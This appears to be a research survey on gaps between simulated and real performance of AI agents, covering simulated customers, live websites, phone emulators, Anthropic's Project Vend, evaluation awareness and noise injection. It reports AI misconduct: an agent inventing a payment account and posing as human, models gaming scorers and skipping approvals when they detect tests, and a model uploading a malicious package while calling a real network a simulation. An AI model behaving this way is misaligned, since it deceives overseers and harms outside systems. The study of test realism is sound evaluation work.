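$$\psi_s(T_s,J_s)-\psi_r(T_r,J_r) = \underbrace{\psi_s(T_s,J_s)-\psi_s(T_r,J_s)}_{\text{tasks}} + \underbrace{\psi_s(T_r,J_s)-\psi_s(T_r,J_r)}_{\text{scorer}} + \underbrace{\psi_s(T_r,J_r)-\psi_r(T_r,J_r)}_{\text{gap}}$$

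Only the last part is the sim-to-real gap, and the first two can be positive or negative. Changing the harness adds another term of the same kind, and so does testing on a different date, since a website's pages may change between the two tests.

### People in place of simulated users

Two studies from 2026 replace the simulated customer in τ-bench with people and leave the agent, tools, database and scorer unchanged. The shop is still a mock one, so the studies measure only the part of the gap between simulation and deployment that comes from the customer.

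For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 retail and airline tasks. Three people attempted each task, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of sessions with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Chance could move the human figure by about 4 points either way, which is too little to explain the 14-point gap. The 77.8 percent result was the highest among many simulators. Most general-purpose models overestimated the agent's success, but usually by less. The four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users all gave scores below the human baseline. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, not to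 greater realism. One of the four sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer-service agent.

The simulators made the agent's work easier in several ways. The table compares GPT-4o in the role of the customer with the human participants.

| Share of the customer's messages, percent | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| Contains a polite phrase | 49.0 | 15.3 |
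| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Proposes a different approach | 19.1 | 8.4 |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o gave the customer's full name and postcode in a complete sentence, said it had no order number, and finished in three turns. The human participant typed only the name and postcode, got an authentication error, tried a username, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. That session took eight turns. When agents made mistakes, people tended to become curt and repeat themselves, while the simulators apologized and suggested something else.

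The word counts behind the table are approximate. For example, the measures of frustration and changes of approach cover every message, even in sessions where the agent made no mistake. Simulators also differ from one another. GPT-5-mini changed its approach less often than people did on a sample of 50 tasks, whereas GPT-4o changed its approach more often than people did.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used fewer tasks but a more varied group of people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person attempted four tasks. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. They set the difficulty levels by running each task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, so the agent succeeded three times out of five on a task at the 60 percent level.

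Because the levels run evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the agent's average score with simulated customers was 50 percent by construction. With the American participants it was 45.2 percent. At some levels the errors were larger, and they went in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of the American participants on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0 percent on the tasks at the 60 percent level.

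Some of the first error is probably a statistical artefact. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20 percent, it fails five runs in a row with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, so some tasks land in the bottom group through bad luck and would do better in any new test, even one with the same simulator. The drop on the 60 percent tasks is harder to explain this way. The agent averaged about 68 percent over all 115 retail tasks, so by chance alone these tasks should have stayed near 60 percent or risen slightly in a new test. However, each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task can change its average considerably.

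Both studies summarize such errors with a calibration error. They sort tasks into groups by difficulty and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,\left|p_s(b) - p_r(b)\right|$$

where $p_s(b)$ and $p_r(b)$ are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers in group $b$, and $w_b$ is that group's share of the tasks or sessions. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel, and random variation alone makes the result positive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues provide a useful baseline by comparing their groups of human participants with one another, which gives an error of 8.1 points. The best simulator on this measure, GPT-4o, has an error of 9.6 points, and GPT-5.1 has 17.2. A well-chosen simulator can therefore predict success rates for broad groups of tasks nearly as well as another group of people would, even though it doesn't talk like them.

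Seshadri and colleagues report an error of 15.1 points for the American participants, without a comparable human baseline. The error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, in 39.4 percent of sessions compared with 50.6 percent. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between young participants from the other three countries were not significant. A developer who tests only with simulated customers would see one average and miss that the agent serves some customers worse than others.

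The causes of failure also differ between simulated and human customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with each. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9 percent and the customer alone in 40.0 percent. With people, the figures were 24.5 percent and 62.2 percent. A developer working from simulated failures would therefore concentrate on the agent's execution, even though many conversations with people fail because the customer is vague, misunderstands something or does only part of what the task requires.

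This result also limits what the human scores mean, because the participants were acting out written instructions. If a participant overlooks an instruction to ask for a second refund, τ-bench counts the session as a failure, although a real customer who wanted one refund and got it would be satisfied. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from mistakes in role-play. Other features of the design probably make the human customers easier to serve than real ones. They were paid to finish and had no money at stake, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a language model to discard sessions in which the participant had not followed the instructions well enough, whereas a real shop has to serve confused customers too.

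The τ-bench scorer and the participants often disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the sessions that the scorer marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it marked as successes. Either can be wrong, since the scorer can reject a valid alternative solution, and a customer, who can't see the database, may believe a refund went through when it didn't.

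Prompting the simulator to behave more like a person had mixed results when Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Polite phrases fell from 44 to 28 percent of messages, closer to the 11 percent for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist. More practically, they suggest running large tests with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller sample to check that the ranking of agents stays the same.

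Neither study trained an agent, so the studies show how simulated customers distort a test score, but not what an agent learns from them. If every customer in the refund agent's training supplies a name, an email address and an order number in the first message, the agent probably gets hardly any reward for learning how to ask for them.

### Live websites

For web agents, the usual sandbox is a set of copied websites on the researcher's own machines, and WebArena is the best-known example. A live benchmark sends the agent to the actual sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a live benchmark called Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. People judged every attempt by six agents. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3 percent of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3 percent, and the other four agents completed 28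 to 31 percent.

Developers had been reporting success rates close to 90 percent for recent agents on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. Both benchmarks use live websites, but their tasks and scorers differ. WebVoyager covers only 15 sites, and Xue and colleagues showed that a trivial agent, which searches Google and opens a result, can solve 51 percent of a sample of its tasks. The same agent solved 22 percent of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic scorer also tends to accept false claims in an agent's final answer. The fall from 90 to 61 percent therefore belongs to the first two parts of the equation above and is not a sim-to-real gap.

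The scorer can account for a very large share of the gap between simulated and real results. Xue and colleagues reproduce figures from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agents' attempts graded by people. Human judges accepted 55.1 percent of Claude 3.7's attempts at WebArena tasks, while 30.8 percent passed WebArena's own rules. On the live web, Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3 percent with human judges. Compared with that score, the human-judged WebArena figure suggests almost no gap, while the rule-based figure suggests that the agent does 25.5 points better on live sites than on copies. Neither conclusion is sound, because the tasks and the software around the model also differ.

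Live-web scores have since risen, but they depend heavily on who ran the test and how. In the table, *HyWe* refers to an October 2026 paper on web agents. The 2025 runs come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an independent evaluation project. The highest scores come from *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, a list maintained by Steel.dev, which sells browser software.

| Online-Mind2Web | Score, percent | Listed by |
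|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness | 42.3 | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | *HyWe* |
| Operator, human judges | 61.3 | Xue and colleagues |
| Navigator, automatic judge | 64.7 | Steel.dev |
| Navigator, human judges | 78.7 | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 | *HyWe* |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0 | Steel.dev |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0 | Steel.dev |

GPT-5 has two scores 15 points apart, and Navigator, an agent from Yutori, scores 14 points higher when people judge it instead of an automatic judge. GPT-5.4 is 18 points ahead of its successor. These differences are as large as many of the losses that researchers attribute to realism. Steel.dev itself warns that scores depend on the judge. The independent leaderboard can't resolve these differences for current systems because, according to its *Online Mind2Web* page, the project has paused adding new models. The best agents probably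 now complete most of these tasks, but the difference between 75 and 97 percent is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

Live benchmarks are also tidier than the web. Xue and colleagues left out ambiguous tasks and sites that block bots with CAPTCHAs. They had earlier examined 650 tasks from an offline benchmark published in 2023 and found that 47 percent were impossible by 2025 or had outdated solutions. A sandbox built from a copy of the web made at the same time as that benchmark would have kept working, but its scores would have become a steadily worse measure of performance on the current web.

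*Back to Basics* (2026) removed 107 WebVoyager tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from the researchers' network, which raised one agent's score from 60.3 to 69.2 percent. On Online-Mind2Web, removing 20 tasks raised the same agent's score only from 25.7 to 26.1 percent. The researchers also waited two minutes between visits to the same site, because bot checks became more frequent as requests from one address increased. A copied website does not react this way to the agent's own traffic. A deployed agent that visits a shop thousands of times a day from one data centre may trigger the checks, while one that works inside a customer's own browser may not.

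### Phones

Tests of phone agents mostly use AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks that run on an emulator (a program that imitates an Android phone). *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) adds 24 kinds of disturbance to those tasks. Some change what the agent sees, such as the font size or screen orientation. Others interrupt it with adverts, permission requests and notifications, or delay or drop its taps. Each task has one fixed disturbance, the same for every agent.

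The agents never leave the emulator, although the title suggests a real setting, so this is a perturbation test like those described earlier. One advantage over comparing separate benchmarks is that the tasks and the scorer stay the same. Liu, Da and colleagues report that eight open models lose 13 to 36 points. The six models from the GUI-Owl family lose 13 to 25. UI-TARS-1.5-7B loses 36, but its undisturbed score comes from its developer's paper, so a difference in set-up may account for part of the loss. The other UI-TARS model has the same problem, and its scores by category imply a loss of only about 7 points.

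Changes to the display hurt most agents more than unreliable taps did. An agent that has learned where a button usually is may keep tapping the old position after the screen rotates, in extreme cases dozens of times. Dropped taps did less harm because these agents repeat an action that has no visible effect. In the tool-calling tests, by contrast, failed calls were among the most damaging faults. Repeating a tap is also usually harmless, unlike repeating a refund. Interruptions caused less obvious errors, with some agents closing a pop-up correctly and then resuming the wrong part of the task or stopping as though they had finished it.

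Liu, Da and colleagues also tested a remedy that requires no training. Before each action, the model checks whether it is repeating itself, whether its last action worked, whether something is blocking the screen and whether it is still on course. For one GUI-Owl model, the checks reduced failed tasks from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The checks therefore helped in both conditions, but the gap between the two barely changed, from 16 tasks to 15.

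Several phone makers and model developers now test on physical devices. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) and *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) both argue that emulators start from simplified states and miss the accounts, changing pages and business rules of commercial apps. For example, a shopping app on someone's phone may have old items in the basket, an expired voucher and an outdated saved address. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of human-written tasks that runs on live Android devices with real apps, accounts and networks. Some of the requests deliberately omit information that the agent needs.

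The 32-billion-parameter version of GUI-Owl-1.5 has been tested in both settings. It completed about 68 percent of the AndroidWorld tasks in the undisturbed emulator and 43 percent with disturbances. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reports scores of 32.4 and 60.9 percent for it on two sets of real-device tasks. Both are lower than the clean emulator score, as one would expect if agents do worse on real devices. But they differ from each other by 28 points, more than the drop caused by the disturbances, so the choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice between an emulator and a phone. Measuring the gap between the two settings would require using the same apps, requests and judge in both.

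### Training in one environment and testing in another

The comparisons so far test agents that were already trained. A few projects train an agent in an artificial environment and then test it elsewhere, which comes closer to showing how much performance is lost by training there. For these projects, it is especially important to check what "real" means.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) presents DreamGym, in which a language model replaces the training environment. The model predicts the environment's response to each action, using step-by-step reasoning and a store of past interactions that initially come from the original environment. DreamGym also generates new tasks to match the agent's current ability. On WebArena, it outperformed all the alternatives tested by more than 30 percent. In sim-to-real experiments, an agent trained first in the simulated environment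 and then in the original one improved further and needed far fewer interactions with the original.

In these experiments, "real" means the environment that DreamGym simulates. WebArena is a sandbox of copied websites, so an agent that moves there from DreamGym goes from a simulation of the sandbox to the sandbox itself. The result still shows that errors in the simulation need not prevent learning, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on a live site. The experiment with a second stage of training instead measures how much interaction the first stage saves, and the second stage gives the agent a chance to unlearn whatever the simulation got wrong.

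Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, take the opposite approach and build a single company in detail. Corecraft simulates a customer-support organization with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of 14 types. They trained the open model GLM 4.6 there with GRPO for one pass through the training tasks. Its pass rate on Corecraft tasks held back from training rose from 25.37 to 36.76 percent. It also improved on three outside benchmarks: by 4.5 percent on a BFCL category that requires several calls at once, 7.4 percent on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and 6.8 percent on Tool Decathlon, another tool-use benchmark.

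The gains on the three outside benchmarks are evidence of transfer and make it unlikely that the model only memorized Corecraft's records and tools, but none of these tests put the agent to work for an actual company. The τ²-bench shop has the same simulated customers and undisturbed tools as the tests above, so an agent could improve there without getting better at handling a time-out or a curt customer.

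Mehta and colleagues suggest that the gains depend largely on the environment's quality, diversity and realism. To test this, they would need to train a second copy of the model for the same number of steps in a simpler environment. DeepSeek, as described earlier, also obtained gains on outside benchmarks from synthetic tasks, so some transfer may come from practice with tools of any sort. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which owns Corecraft and other training environments and has a commercial interest in showing that detailed environments are worth paying for. That isn't a reason to reject their results, but a comparison run by a buyer would be more persuasive.

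*OpenWebRL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model averages 68.4 percent over three live-web benchmarks after online reinforcement learning, ahead of many larger systems. Without a matching agent trained in simulation, this result can't show whether the live setting made the difference. The training experiments below include this kind of comparison, between simulated and live-search training, from Qwen-AgentWorld.

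### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the closest match to the refund agent's move from a mock shop to a real one. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed stock and prices and dealt with customers on Slack, the office messaging system.

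Even this shop was partly simulated. The customers, goods and money were real, but Anthropic says Claudius's email tool could not send real emails and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The experiment therefore tested how Claudius dealt with real customers much more than how it dealt with real suppliers.

Vending-Bench had already shown some of these problems. In its original tests, every model had runs that failed because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or became absorbed in an invented crisis, from which it seldom recovered. Something similar to the invented crisis happened in the office, when Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The simulation was a reasonable guide to this kind of failure because the failure results from running an agent for a long time, and the agents ran for a long time in both settings.

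Vending-Bench was a poor guide to what customers would do in the office shop. It uses a formula to turn prices and other conditions into sales, so no simulated customer can ask for a discount. Anthropic reports that employees in the office talked Claudius into selling goods at a substantial loss, most famously tungsten cubes. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that Claudius often set the wrong prices and invented a Venmo account for payments. The shop lost money, while IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that some models accumulate substantial net worth over a simulated year in Vending-Bench. The two results involve different models, goods and lengths of time, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between simulated and real performance. The bargaining is more informative, because even a higher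 score in the simulation couldn't have shown how an agent would respond to customers who bargain.

In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.0, and gave it better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the business became profitable, weeks with negative margins largely ended and discounts fell by about 80 percent. The manager had trouble asserting its authority, however, and Claudius failed in new ways. *Project Vend* describes how it mishandled a report of shoplifting and offered someone work at less than the minimum wage. An agent could not make either mistake in a vending simulation without thieves or employees.

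A builder could now add hagglers and shoplifters to Vending-Bench so that an agent could practise with them. The minimum-wage offer is harder to anticipate because it arose from an open-ended conversation in which Claudius could propose almost anything. Builders can't feasibly cover every such proposal in advance, but requiring a person to approve any job offer would have stopped this one.

The office was an unusual market, however, because Anthropic's employees knew they were dealing with an AI system and some set out to trick it. They probably tried to manipulate it more in a month than an ordinary snack shop's customers would, so the incidents show what can go wrong but not how often it would. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results, since Anthropic sells the model and Andon Labs is in the business of evaluating such systems.

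The improvement in the second phase is also hard to explain because, as IntuitionLabs points out, the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together. The newer model may have resisted haggling better, or the new tools may have made it check costs before agreeing to a price. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old ones, would separate these explanations. Testing all four combinations in Vending-Bench too would show whether the simulation at least ranks them in the same order as the shop. For a developer choosing between agents, that may matter more than the size of the gap.

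## Models that recognise a simulated environment

Anthropic's office shop lost money partly because its customers did things that simulated customers could not. An agent can also do worse in production without encountering anything new, if it can tell production from simulation and behaves differently in each.

Suppose every customer in the refund agent's mock shop is called John Smith or Jane Doe, has an email address at example.com and has never bought anything before. These details don't make refunds harder, but they appear in every rollout, so the agent is only rewarded for what it does when they are present. An update that makes the agent more likely to confirm a customer's identity may do so in all conversations, or mainly in those with such details. Both outcomes earn the same training score, so the reward doesn't favour the general one. In the real shop, without these details, the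 agent may fall back on habits from earlier training.

This can happen without any concept of a test, but language models have one because their pretraining text discusses benchmarks and sandboxes. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test and not in deployment *evaluation awareness*. An agent with this ability could learn to close tickets early only where a scorer rewards it, or to check its work only where it expects the work to be scored.

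Let $q_s$ be the share of simulated sessions that the agent treats as simulated, and $q_r$ the share of real sessions that it treats as simulated. Let $b_1$ be its success rate in sessions it treats as simulated and $b_0$ its success rate in the rest. If the two settings are otherwise equally hard, then

$$G(\pi) = (q_s - q_r)(b_1 - b_0)$$

Suppose the agent treats 90 percent of mock sessions and 10 percent of real ones as simulated, and succeeds in 95 percent of the sessions it treats as simulated but only 70 percent of the others. It then succeeds in 92.5 percent of sessions in the mock shop and 72.5 percent in the real one. The gap would disappear if the agent treated the same share of mock and real sessions as simulated, or if its success rate were the same whether or not it treated a session as simulated. Evidence that models recognise tests therefore isn't enough to show that they behave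 differently in them.

### Recognition or fragility

A fragile agent fails in production because it can't handle something there, whereas an agent that reacts to cues is able to do the right thing but does something else. Both score high in simulation and low in production, so a developer has to vary the cues separately from the difficulty to tell them apart. The table gives invented success rates for the refund agent in four versions of the mock shop.

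| Version of the mock shop | Fragile agent, percent | Agent that reacts to cues, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names, no faults | 95 | 95 |
| Realistic names, no faults | 95 | 70 |
| Placeholder names, time-outs | 70 | 95 |
| Realistic names, time-outs | 70 | 70 |

Realistic names don't make a refund harder, so a drop in the second row suggests that the agent reacts to cues. The developer can also run the test in reverse by giving a test account in the real shop a placeholder name and checking whether the agent's success rate recovers.

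The results may be less clear in practice, because an agent may treat time-outs as evidence of a real system or make mistakes with any unfamiliar name. A control with new but equally artificial names would detect the second problem. With access to the model's weights, researchers can instead leave the text unchanged and use *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken its representation of being in a test.

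### How often models recognise a test

The most direct claim about training environments comes from Federico Cassano, the research lead on Cursor's Composer 2. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he says that these environments must imitate a user's computer as closely as possible because the model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake. It then behaves differently than in production, trying tricks that earn more reward. Cassano was well placed to notice this, and his account fits Cursor's decision to train against a copy of its production back end. But he gives no rates or examples, and reinforcement learning can also reinforce such tricks in a model that hasn't recognised its environment as fake. His statement is therefore weak evidence that recognition causes the behaviour and no evidence of how large the effect is.

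OpenAI has published figures on how well a model recognises tests, though not training environments. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave sessions produced by GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real traffic or an evaluation. The sessions included replayed traffic, which consists of real conversations in which the model writes a new final reply. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning in the sessions for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its work is overseen or scored.

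| GPT-5.2 sessions, percent | Classified as a test when asked | Metagaming during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.1 | 0.08 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9 | 1.5 |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.5 | 16.9 |
| SWE-Bench (software issues) | 100 | 29.1 |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100 | 76.0 |

The difference $q_s - q_r$ is about 0.95 for traditional tests and close to zero for replays if the answers reflect how the model treats sessions while working on them. The second column suggests that they often don't, since the detector recognised nearly every AIME session but GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about scoring while solving the problems.

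The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of simulation from the effect of task type. The real traffic came from ChatGPT conversations, while the tests were largely exam questions and coding tasks. Williams and colleagues found that the detector relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. These results don't show how often a model would recognise a mock shop whose tasks match those of the real one.

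Training can make models more likely to recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities. A single run without a comparison in more realistic environments can't show whether clean mock data caused the rise.

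*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) follows two open models, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, through successive stages of training. It measures how often their replies to prompts from an honesty benchmark show any sign, however weak, that the model recognised a test. For the larger model, the share of such replies rose from 0.9 percent after pretraining to 3.4 percent after training on example answers, and reached 6.1 percent in the final reasoning version. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent after the example answers but ended at 3.2 percent, so later training doesn't always increase the share.

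A model may internally distinguish a test from real use without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models, and in all of them a simple linear classifier could use the model's activations to separate benchmark prompts from real users' prompts, although at least 93.9 percent of replies contained no sign of recognition. The two sets of prompts also differed in topic, style and length, which could account for some of the separation. For individual prompts, the classifier's output was barely related to whether the model mentioned a test.

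### Details that give a simulation away

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90 percent of the reasons were about the format of the task or synthetic inputs, such as mock websites and oversimplified variable names. Near 12 billion, this share fell to about 60 percent, and about 35 percent of the reasons came from recognising a known benchmark or inferring the purpose of the request.

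When telltale wording was removed, the models changed their classification from test to deployment for an average of 48 percent of the prompts, and adding steering raised this to about 71 percent. A developer who replaces names like "John Smith" with realistic ones may therefore remove only some of the cues. But Singh and Chaudhary measured how the models classified the prompts, not how well they did the task. A model's stated reasons may also differ from the ones that determined its answer.

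An agent's tools and their outputs can also reveal that its environment is simulated. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) examined tests made with Petri, an open-source program in which one language model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools for another. Without enough guidance, Petri defined suspiciously convenient tools and returned outputs that looked obviously fake. The researchers replaced the invented tools and system prompt with ones modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then had Petri simulate ordinary tasks taken from their colleagues' sessions. When asked to pick the simulated session from a pair, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time.

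The same models could still identify simulated sessions that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, because the tasks were unusual. Souly and colleagues therefore separate awareness caused by the environment from awareness caused by the task. Awareness caused by the task distorts a comparison between simulation and production less when production contains the same tasks in the same proportions, since they would raise the same suspicion there. For a refund agent with ordinary requests, the environment is the more important source of cues.

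Realistic components make simulated sessions harder to distinguish from real ones, but how much depends on the model and the comparison. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They measured the share of pairs in which a judge model labelled the simulated session as the real one, so 50 percent would mean that the judge did no better than chance. In tests of cheating on coding tasks, the share rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent.

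Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, went further by running the tested model inside a real coding agent's software. In coding tests, this raised the same measure from 9 to 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2 to 3 percent for Opus 4.8. They also had a copy of the tested model criticize each simulated message and tool reply before it was sent, and choose the most realistic version. Across a broader set of tests, this raised the measure from 10 to 26 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1 to 6 percent for GPT-5.5.

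Even when Ahlqvist and colleagues started from the first message of real coding sessions to keep the task the same, neither technique alone reached 20 percent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues got a result much closer to parity. The newer models may be better at detecting simulations, but the two studies also used different sessions and pairings.

### Whether recognition changes what the agent does

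A model may remark that it is being tested without changing what it does next. Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5, working without extended reasoning, mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 percent of cases. Models that made such remarks often carried on with the task and later reasoned as though the situation were real. Counting remarks is therefore a poor way to estimate $b_1 - b_0$. To measure that difference, researchers have to change the model's apparent belief and see whether its actions change too.

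Experiments disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by inserting or removing thoughts about evaluation in their reasoning. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites steering experiments in which changing models' internal representation of a test altered how readily they complied with harmful requests.

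One possible explanation is that recognising a simulation matters mainly when the best action depends on who is watching or who could be harmed. The correct refund for a broken kettle is the same in a mock shop as in a real one, so recognising the mock shop should hardly affect the calculation. It could, however, affect whether the agent asks for approval or admits that a refund failed.

Making a test more realistic is a less precise way to measure the effect, because it can change more than the model's belief about whether the setting is real. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that their measure of worrying behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. But the realistic versions were also longer and less blunt, and gave the models different opportunities. For example, Opus 4.8 skipped approval steps more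 often, but some of those steps existed only in the realistic versions. This result can help developers find such failures, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 skips approvals because it believes the setting is real.

An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulation. Anthropic investigated an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 in which the prompt described a simulated security exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

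Anthropic then edited the evidence at points in the transcript and reran the model from there. Stronger signs that the network was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the tool replies without the earlier context were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The stated belief may therefore have served partly to justify the attack rather than cause it. Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training.

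In the formula above, mistaking production for a simulation raises $q_r$ and shrinks the gap. A smaller gap is not reassuring if the agent learned in simulation that mistakes harm no one, because it then acts on that lesson in the real shop too.

### Noise as camouflage and as a cue

None of these studies directly tests whether adding typos and time-outs would make a mock shop harder to recognise, if perfect records are what reveal it. A direct test would add this noise to an otherwise unchanged training environment and measure recognition before and after. A simple calculation shows why the result would depend on the amount of noise.

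If 1 percent of tool calls fail in production, independently of one another, a session of ten calls without a failure is only about 1.1 times as likely in a mock shop that never fails as in the real one. An agent can therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of failures. If the builder instead makes 40 percent of mock calls fail, the rate in the *BENCH2ROBUST* stress test, a ten-call session with four failures is about 127,000 times as likely in the mock shop as in the real one. The added noise makes the simulation far easier to recognise. An agent could learn to keep retrying in sessions full of failures but never do so after an occasional time-out in production.

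The form of the noise matters too. If every time-out in training has the same wording, the agent may learn to respond to that wording. Noise copied from production records avoids this problem, and work by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI indirectly supports using it. When a language model imitated the tools in replayed coding sessions, a discriminator mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6 percent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the imitator the original session, including any failed calls, along with the matching code, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Each addition helped on its own, but the researchers didn't isolate the effect of the recorded failures.

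A developer can use the same kind of test to check added noise, as long as the real sessions in the comparison also contain failures. Otherwise the judge can label every session with an error as simulated. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) similarly includes 10 sessions with misbehaviour among its 30 real ones, so that misbehaviour doesn't reveal which sessions are tests.

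Builders can mostly keep noise realistic while following the earlier advice to make rare cases common in training. For example, merged accounts can appear far more often than in production if each session remains plausible, because the agent sees only one session at a time and can't observe how often such accounts occur across the whole run. Putting a merged account, three time-outs and a misspelt address in the same conversation would reveal that the environment is simulated.

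## Training experiments with injected noise and errors

The perturbation tests did not establish whether clean training makes agents fragile. Several groups have tested this with matched or nearly matched pairs of training runs, adding typos, failed calls and misleading replies to only one run in each pair. Most then test the agents on benchmarks with artificial noise, so their results are good evidence about faults that researchers designed but weaker evidence about unplanned faults.

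### From robots to tool calls

Domain randomization comes from robotics. A simulated robot's friction, weight and surface textures never exactly match those of the real one, so a policy that depends on the simulator's exact values may fail in the laboratory. Domain randomization draws these values from a wide range during training, so that the range is more likely to include the real ones. Zhou and colleagues, who adapt the method to tool calls, cite several robotics papers as its source, including Tobin and colleagues (2017) on moving neural networks from simulation to the real world and Peng and colleagues (2018) on randomizing a robot's dynamics.

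The designer has to decide how wide to make the range, because a narrow one may not cover real conditions and a very wide one may be too hard to learn from. In OpenAI's 2019 work on a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube, the range widened automatically as the policy improved.

Much of this also applies to agents that use tools. Zhou and colleagues replace sensor noise with noisy text, motors that respond differently from the simulated ones with failed tool calls, and physical clutter with distracting tools. A training program can also widen the range of noise automatically as the agent improves.

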